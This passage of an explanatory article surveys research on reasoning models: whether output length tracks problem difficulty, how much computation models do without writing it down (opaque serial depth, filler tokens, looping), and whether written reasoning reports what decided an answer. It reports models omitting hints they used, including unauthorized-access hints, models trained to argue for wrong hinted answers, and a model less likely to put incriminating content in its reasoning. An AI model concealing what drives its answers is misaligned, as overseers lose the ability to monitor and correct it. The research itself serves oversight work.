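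A useful test for any such display is whether it could stay the same if a stored script replaced the language model, as the voice, the avatar's face and the "Thinking" label all could.

### Longer reasoning where people take longer

The number of tokens is probably a better sign of effort than speed, because it depends on the model. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a chain of thought before they answer, and its length can range from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. Each token takes about the same computation, so the length is a fair measure of how much went into the answer. It may also indicate how hard the problem was.

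In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the time people took on each problem with the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote. They used seven kinds of task: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and the visual puzzles known as ARC. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on its effort.

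The model used more tokens on problems that took people longer. Within a task, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with an average of 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Across tasks, it was 0.97, but that figure compares seven pairs of averages, so it mostly reflects large differences between kinds of task. Arithmetic was the quickest for both people and models, and ARC was the slowest.

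### Three objections and the replies

Three critics responded in letters to *PNAS*, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. Dujmović argued that a correlation between two systems' behaviour doesn't show that they work in the same way, and compared the systems to a bird and a car. Presumably both would take longer over longer journeys, but that wouldn't show how either one moves. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how the two systems spend effort, not in the steps by which they reach an answer. On this view, the match needs explaining, and a shared mechanism is only one possible explanation.

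Hu objected that the tokens may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce later text without recording the computation that decides the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text's length can track difficulty even if the text isn't an accurate record. This seems right about length, since a person who mutters nonsense while doing sums will still mutter for longer over a hard one.

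In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made the most testable objection, because they changed the length of a model's reasoning and measured the effect on accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks at several effort settings, including one that removed the reasoning entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six, though it should have fallen if the model needed the extra tokens to solve the problems. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as to add double-digit ones, although people took longer on the double-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to write more for problems that look hard because its training data paired harder problems with longer solutions.

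Their result depends partly on how easy the tasks were. The reasoning models did so well on the arithmetic that later researchers left it out of their comparisons of right and wrong answers. When a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the length of its output can't measure *necessary* work, although it may still follow difficulty. De Varda and colleagues replied that length is linked to accuracy and varies with the main things that make a problem complex.

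### A ceiling or a dial

Many models have a "reasoning effort" setting. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested it on two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort, using six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks. On the arithmetic problems, the average number of tokens was almost the same at low and high effort. It changed more on the logic and relational problems, but still by little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting works as an upper limit, while the model's training largely determines how much it writes for each problem.

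The correlation with human response times across tasks hardly changed either. It was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Hu and Wang take this as evidence that the match is a lasting product of training. But the effort setting barely changed the output length, so it could hardly have changed the correlation, and they acknowledge that the result would be uninformative if the manipulation failed. Their statistical test was also inconclusive.

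Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are a more direct answer to Vankov and colleagues. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways: addition against subtraction, sums without carrying against sums with it, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. Models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A general habit of writing at length would not easily produce this pattern. Hu and Wang used 168 sums, while Vankov and colleagues used 12 to compare single and double digits, which may be why they missed an effect of this size.

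The ceiling may not apply to other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* studied models that make choices over several steps, and estimated that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium. For GPT-5, raising the setting has a much larger effect, although "minimal" may be close to switching reasoning off. The paper also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when the choice included a default option meant to steer it. The model may have spent the extra tokens evaluating the default. If so, the length of its output depended on how the problem was presented as well as on the problem itself.

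### Training shapes how much a model writes

Hu and Wang cite an experiment on small models trained to imitate the written solutions of a larger reasoning model. The small models still wrote at length, but the correlation between output length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Evidently, a model can easily learn to write long chains of thought without learning the link between length and difficulty.

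In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, solved it. The number of operations A* needs gives an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new mazes generated by the same method as the training mazes, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the difficulty. On mazes of a different style, the relationship disappeared.

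Palod and colleagues also tested the model on grids without walls. These were the easiest problems, but the model solved only 5 out of 100, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. They concluded that length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on how hard it is. Their model had about 380 million parameters and learned only by imitation, whereas developers also train most commercial reasoning models with rewards for correct answers. So the experiment shows that length can depend on how familiar a problem is, but not that it does in a model such as DeepSeek-R1.

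Developers can also train output length directly. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports on a method that gives a model two small tasks and a combination of them, then selects solutions in which the effort on the combined task is close to the sum of the efforts on the two small ones. In one small model, the mismatch fell by 40.5%. Before that training, its effort did not add up as it would if length measured the work a task requires.

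### One answer and the average of many

Most of the strong correlations are between averages. The evidence is weaker for a single case, such as one long chain of thought that a user sees.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared people and six reasoning models on a task with no correct answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post from each pair that was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. The models judged the same pairs. Davidson made some choices hard by giving both posts the same slur, so that people could not just pick the more offensive word. People took 31% longer over these pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. When the pairs were grouped by the kinds of slur they contained, the correlation between people's decision time and the length of the models' output was between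 0.85 and 0.93. For individual decisions, it was only between 0.15 and 0.19, so one measure accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

Much of the difference is noise in the human times, since people read at different speeds and get distracted. Models add noise as well. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) used 160 short stories and had about 30 people per story, along with several models, choose the better of two explanations for how the story got from its beginning to its end. People's times depended heavily on the length of the text, so Arthur removed that effect before comparing them with the length of the models' output. Running GPT-OSS-20B 25 times with some randomness and averaging the lengths raised its correlation with human times from 0.41 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model told to think step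 by step, also had a weak correlation, and DeepSeek-R1's was not reliably higher. Part of the match may therefore come from ordinary text generation rather than training to reason.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no consistent match between the number of reasoning tokens models used and the time people took to answer in a task that relies on intuition about language. They used invented Italian words such as "mavinchi", and asked people and models which of two options was closer in meaning to a third word. Only one of eight comparisons gave a significant correlation, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did. Each comparison had only 50 items, so the study could have missed a weak correlation.

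Wang (2026) reanalyzed the data of de Varda and colleagues in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. On the ARC puzzles, the models' rank correlations with human times were modest, between 0.16 and 0.30.

| Study | Task | Correlation with human time, item by item |
|---|---|---|
| De Varda and colleagues | Seven reasoning tasks | 0.57 on average |
| Arthur | Explaining short stories, reasoning models | 0.23 to 0.55 |
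| Wang | Visual puzzles (ARC) | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Davidson | Judging hate speech | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Chen and colleagues | Meanings of invented words | −0.10 to 0.28 |

These studies used different models and different ways of calculating the correlation, so the exact order means little. But the match is clearly weaker on most of the newer tasks than in the original study. Davidson suggests using length to pick moderation cases for a person to review. This could still work, because the selected cases need only include more hard ones than a random sample would.

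### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

When Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, the models' failed attempts were longer, although people often take a long chain of thought as a sign of care and a reason to trust the answer. The models' failures on ARC also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successes of the same length. Among people, successful attempts at an ARC puzzle took about a quarter longer than failed ones. Some people gave up early, while others worked for a long time and still failed.

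Intuitive reasoning showed a similar difference between people and models. On relational problems, the result for the models changed with the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight mistakes. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang compared different models on the same problem rather than repeated attempts by one model. Even so, people and models can both spend longer on hard problems but differ in which attempts take them longer.

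Other measurements suggest that length beyond some point is a bad sign. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) looked at repeated attempts at problems from a demanding mathematics competition. On several problems, the model's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, peaked and then fell. In multiplication, the model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, however much it wrote.

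Comparing the effort of different models by the length of their output is even riskier. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens on a set of logic puzzles, but GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty and used its tokens most efficiently. Models used more tokens on harder puzzles, but the number of tokens had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a measure of how efficiently the reasoning led to its answer. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) said that much of the text isn't useful and that "you can actually take it out."

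*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a measure of effort based on what happens within each forward pass. Every token goes through all the layers, but the model's prediction may settle early or keep changing until the last few. The measure is the share of tokens in the text whose predictions settle late, which the paper calls *deep-thinking tokens*. On four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, this share correlated strongly with accuracy in several families of open models. The researchers also used it to choose among several answers to the same question, by selecting the attempts with the largest share. Calculating the share requires the prediction at each layer, which an ordinary chatbot does not show its users.

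## How much can a model compute without writing it down?

A model also computes between one token and the next, and that computation doesn't appear in its written reasoning. The amount is about the same for each token, but it limits the model less than the order in which the computation has to happen.

### One after another or side by side

Adding eight numbers takes one person seven steps. Four people can do it in three rounds, by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those results in pairs, then adding the last two. With enough helpers, 1,024 numbers take ten rounds. Other calculations don't split up this way. If the instructions are to square a number, reverse the digits and do the same again ten times, the helpers have to wait, because each repetition needs the result of the one before. Work that many helpers can share is *parallel*, and work in which each step needs the previous result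 is *serial*.

A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel but little in series. Within a layer, all the heads run at once, at every position. But each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a model with 32 layers can take only a few dozen large steps in a row. A longer prompt hardly changes this, because a head that fetches information from an earlier position adds it one layer up, and information never moves back to lower layers.

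Only a written token lets a calculation continue through all the layers again, because the token enters the next forward pass at the first layer. But a token chosen from 129,000 options carries at most 17 bits, while an activation in the largest open models holds about 7,000 numbers. Later passes can also read the keys and values that earlier passes stored, but each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so a calculation can't restart from the first layer that way.

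A model has to write something down when a problem needs more steps in a row than its layers allow. It is hard to tell which problems those are, because some that look serial have shortcuts. Suppose a list says that A leads to F, F leads to C and so on, and the question is where eight moves from A end up. Instead of following the moves one at a time, a model could work out where two moves lead from every letter at once, combine those results to get four moves, and combine them again to get eight. That takes three rounds instead of eight. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random.

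### Computing over dots

*Filler tokens* are tokens without content, such as a row of dots, that take the place of written reasoning. They add positions but no layers, so they should let a model do more computation in parallel without letting it take more steps in a row.

Early evidence suggested that ordinary models could not use filler tokens, such as dots, to compute. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recount that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to compute over dots, but only if they were trained on written reasoning for the same task whose steps could run in parallel. More recent large models can use filler tokens without special training. In tests by Ryan Greenblatt, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini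 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step factual questions from 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues had two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer four kinds of question without reasoning in words, with or without filler between the question and the answer.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not tested |
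| Add two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Find a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve linked equations | Each value depends on the one before | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help. A third open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the ability isn't universal. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could produce the filler itself. When it counted to 25 before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%, although only the counting was visible before the answer.

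Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the dots to find out what the models were doing. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number appeared over the early dots and the second over later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

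They also compared filler with written reasoning on the linked equations. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer's position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is what we would expect if dots add room without adding steps, but the comparison covers one task and relies on judging averaged maps by eye.

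A further experiment tested whether the answer depends on what the model stores at the dots. The researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored keys and values from one question's dots into the run on the other. The first question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The stored content affects the answer, but most answers did not switch, so it is not the only influence.

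Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. Their software applies the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the network, subtracts what is common to all examples, adds up the scores and keeps the top 50 tokens. A second AI model receives only this list and guesses what the tested model was working on. Its guesses included the right values for 82% to 94% of the questions that the tested models had answered correctly. Without the second model, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases.

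The second model relied partly on context, such as the names of elements. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from DeepSeek V3's lists for two-fact addition, the second model's success rate fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. It barely helped on the equations, which have no such context.

The researchers limit their claims to tasks like these, where the hidden step is a number or a name and the model is not trying to conceal it. The method would miss computation in the attention patterns, or in parts of an activation that don't correspond to words. An intention to deceive would be harder to find than an atomic number. The method also needs access to activations, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

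### Measuring the longest unreadable chain

*Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a step that people can read. Counting layers gives a rough estimate, but what a layer contains varies between designs, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrowed a measure from the theory of computation.

Any network's calculation can be drawn as a circuit, in which small operations called gates pass numbers to one another. A gate takes one or two numbers and does something simple, such as adding or multiplying them. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the depth of the function is that of the shallowest one:

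$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C\ \text{computes}\ f}\ \max_{P\ \text{in}\ C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is a circuit and $P$ is a path through it. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of the model's parameters. Without this limit, a circuit could make a long calculation look shallow by storing a giant table of answers to every possible input, as the toy program that copied another program's display did.

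The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. If $f_u$ is the function that computes a readable point $u$ from the readable points leading into it, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \text{Depth}(f_u)$$

Each token a model writes ends one stretch of unreadable computation and starts another. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore do a very long serial calculation and still have a low opaque serial depth.

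Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network, meaning the number of gates in a row from input to output. The network has one input, two layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a parameter and applies a simple function, which takes 2 gates. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs, adds the products in two rounds and applies the function, which takes 4. The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of adding, which takes 3, for a total of 9. Doubling both layers to eight units would add one round to each of the two sums and bring the total to 11. Adding a third layer of four units to the original network instead would bring it to 13. Depth grows slowly with a network's width and much faster with its number of layers.

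For Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, the bounds run from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The bound for the smallest model on a text of $T$ tokens is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, so doubling the length of the text adds 8. These are upper bounds because the researchers measured one circuit they had found, and nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Their automatic calculator, which takes seconds instead of hours, gives figures about 28% higher.

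Other designs change the picture more than size does.

| Design | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | With the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds the last activation back in place of a token | With the number of layers times the number of reasoning steps |
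| Lasting memory of activations that the model can read and rewrite | Without limit |

The table is based on the assumption that people can't read the summaries, activations and memories. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "readable" has no precise definition. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at the marked point alone, and whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing.

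### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out a firmer rule for which steps count as readable in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They first published it as a blog post in September 2026. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to imitate human material there, such as text, code or images, and its developers have not added new symbols to what it can output at that step or retrained it to use the output as a code for something else.

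They also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and limit a circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per activation and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is then roughly

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per activation and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976. A more careful count gives 1,954, less than half of the earlier 4,490 for the same model. Most of the difference comes from gates that can do more at once, so depth figures are comparable only when they use the same definition.

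A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, but the rule ignores how training changes the model's text. If training turns the chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth under this definition stays low.

The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent open model, 12,200 of the measured depth comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition, because so few numbers can't hold much reasoning.

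### A model whose depth is 28.6 or 1.1 times as large

How much DiffusionGemma can compute without writing it down depends heavily on which points in its process are treated as readable. This Google model writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, starting from random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens, weighted by their probability.

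*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates two bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If people can't read the vectors, the longest unreadable chain runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016. If they can, each revision ends the chain and the bound is 23,571. The ordinary model on which Google based DiffusionGemma has a bound of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's bound is 28.6 times as large in the first case and 1.1 times as large in the second.

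The two bounds differ by exactly 47 revisions at 12,435 each. The network and its calculations are the same for both, and only the places where the count restarts differ. The larger bound is a worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make its depth about 8 to 10 times that of the ordinary model.

The researchers therefore tested whether the vectors are readable. When they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each vector, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In replies to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of those tokens were identical or similar to a word at or near the same position in the final reply, even at the first revision. So most of what the model passes along seems to be guesses at its own final text, which supports the lower figure.

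Some of DiffusionGemma's working still disappears from the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". In another example, it had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining its answer. It first put 9, then filled in the explanation and changed the answer to 8. Anyone reading the finished text would assume that it wrote the 8 before the explanation.

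Sheffield and colleagues put DiffusionGemma among the designs with high depth, because its vectors never had to resemble human writing. They don't expect tools that read activations to fully replace readable text, and they expect these tools to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on how Google designed and trained DiffusionGemma, and that heavier training with rewards could make the vectors harder to read. The two teams agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a state counts as readable because someone can translate it now or because it began as text.

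### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer* sends its activations through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers, in which the activations pass through layers 2 and 3 three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model has the parameters of a four-layer network but does eight layers of processing per token, so it has the same serial depth as an ordinary eight-layer model. It is unlikely to be as capable, because repeated layers reuse the same knowledge while new layers can store more. Looping every layer many times would also take computation that the model could use to write more tokens.

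Sharing one store of keys and values across all the repetitions of a layer would matter more. A position could then read, at the layer's first repetition, what an earlier position computed at the last. Information could move back down the stack without passing through a written token, so the depth of unwritten computation would grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues count this variant among the serious increases in depth.

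### The dispute over Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. According to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, the company's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added that the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

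This limit puts Astra far from designs that reason for thousands of steps without writing anything. But the limit is loose, and OpenAI has published no layer count for either model. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that ordinary scaling adds about 22% to depth per year, so a doubling would equal three to four years of growth.

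Several safety researchers who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets. Once one leading company uses looping, others may follow and loop further, until nobody can read how their models reach an answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

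Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company doesn't say why. Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth could be a significant cause, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

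Raschka rejects looping as the explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning, arguing that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write less down. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. This argument is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as a sign of concealment. But it doesn't explain why a model would leave out incriminating details in particular, and Raschka accepts that monitorability fell.

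### How far a model gets in one pass

Depth limits how many steps a model can take, but doesn't show how well the model uses them. A more direct approach is to give it problems and forbid written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* does this with 37 sets of problems and compares Astra's success with the time people need for each. The *time horizon* is the length of task at which the model has a 50% success rate. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

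The estimate is rough because many of the problems were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and a direct calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One reader objected that nothing in the data supports this assumption. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

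The results for single tasks don't depend on any of this. In a test that requires following a chain of lookups, Astra made no mistakes with up to ten links, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose from 1% to 55%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a similar number puzzle. Adding 500 counting tokens as filler still raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, so even this model had useful parallel work left to do when it would otherwise have had to answer.

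## Does written reasoning report what decided the answer?

Most AI models write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question, and people read that text to find out why a model gave its answer. They usually assume that the text led the model to its answer, that it mentions whatever influenced the answer, and that the model had not settled on the answer before the text reached it. Any one of these assumptions can be true when the other two are false.

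Anthropic compares the usual experiment to slipping a student a note before an exam. Suppose three students each get a note that says "C", and all of them answer C because of it. Ana works on paper, and the note makes her favour steps that lead to C. She settles on C by the fourth line but keeps comparing the options for another page, and she never mentions the note. Her writing led her to the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that she had a note or when she made up her mind.

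Ben settles on C as soon as he reads the note. He fills a page with comparisons anyway and adds at the end that the note pointed to C. He has written down the cause of his answer, but the writing played no part in his decision. Chloe works in her head, swayed by the note, and writes down each conclusion as she reaches it, without mentioning the note. She would have answered C even if she had written nothing.

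Researchers change the written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. They test whether it includes the causes of the answer by planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning. To find out when the model settled on its answer, they read its activations, or stop it partway through its reasoning and make it answer.

### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a model switches on 40 of 100 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. Its score is 25%, because the 60 questions on which it didn't switch are not counted.

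In April 2025, Anthropic reported how often DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in their written reasoning when they had used it to answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or fake metadata that contained the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and giving it the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

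Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would mention more of what influenced it. The scores rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. A further experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, often arguing in their reasoning that the wrong answer was right, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

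The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the AI model judging the reasoning used a broader definition of a mention. The judging method makes a large difference, since two methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall scores of 69.7% and 82.6%.

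The acknowledgment rate also depended on the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged a hint claiming that the model had picked the answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint saying that the answer came from unauthorized access. Anthropic found the opposite pattern for R1. Young's version of the unauthorized-access hint told the model to use the information, which may have made the hint harder to leave out. Across these studies, reasoning often omitted a known influence, but no single rate applies to models in general.

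Multiple-choice questions with planted answers are also unlike most real uses. Anthropic points out that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. On a task that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, the model may be unable to avoid showing what it relied on.

### Influence without a mention

Results like these led Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, to argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test measures only whether the text names the hint. A short text can't describe everything that happened across billions of operations, so an omission may mean that the account is incomplete rather than false. A hint can also shape the written steps that lead to the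 answer.

To test this, they separated two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. The model writes reasoning $c$ for the plain question and $c_h$ for the hinted one, and $p$ is the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{through the text} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

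For the second effect, the model sees the plain question together with reasoning it wrote when the prompt included the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 when the reasoning comes from the run without the hint, and 0.25 when it comes from the hinted run. The hint is no longer in the prompt, so the extra 0.15 must come from the reasoning.

For the professor hint, the effect through the text was reliably above zero in all three small models tested and on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not name the hint, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in metadata, which gives the answer away, while the effect through the text was generally larger for a subtler hint, in which black squares marked an option. In a simpler test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole reasoning with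 three dots. Among texts that had failed the hint test, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%.

They also had the models try each question many times and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts mentioned the hint. For one model, this reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts with the professor hint but hardly rose for the other two hints. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the chance rises with $k$ for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If 40 attempts adopt the hinted answer and 10 of them mention the hint, the chance is 70% for four attempts but 25% for one, which is all a user normally sees.

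Another weakness is the AI judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the texts it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. The researchers reran two of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. They have good evidence that a text can pass on a hint without naming it. But a reader of such a text still doesn't learn about the hint. The objection therefore changes what we can conclude about the model from a low score, and does little to help someone who wants to know why the model chose C.

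Other experiments confirm that reasoning can change an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three open models. For example, the models almost always included Einstein when asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, so the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding him because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such requests, the usual item appeared in over 99% of answers before the insertion. Afterward it appeared in 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 14% for Qwen3-8B and 7% for Qwen3-235B. The inserted sentences were close to instructions and the models had not written them, so the experiment shows that text in the reasoning can decide an answer, but not how often a model's ordinary reasoning does.

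Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found cases like both Ana's and Ben's. They stopped models after each step of reasoning, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability of the model's final answer. In two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during the reasoning, although the text never acknowledged the hint. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the text sometimes acknowledged the hint when the probability had been high and steady from the start.

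The models also differed in how much they used their reasoning. On questions that call for common sense or analysis, the imitation-trained models changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for full reasoning models. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the text more often omitted causes of the answer on questions where the model began with a weak preference. Answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning were mostly those where it began with a strong preference, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that the text omits its causes.

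### When does the answer settle?

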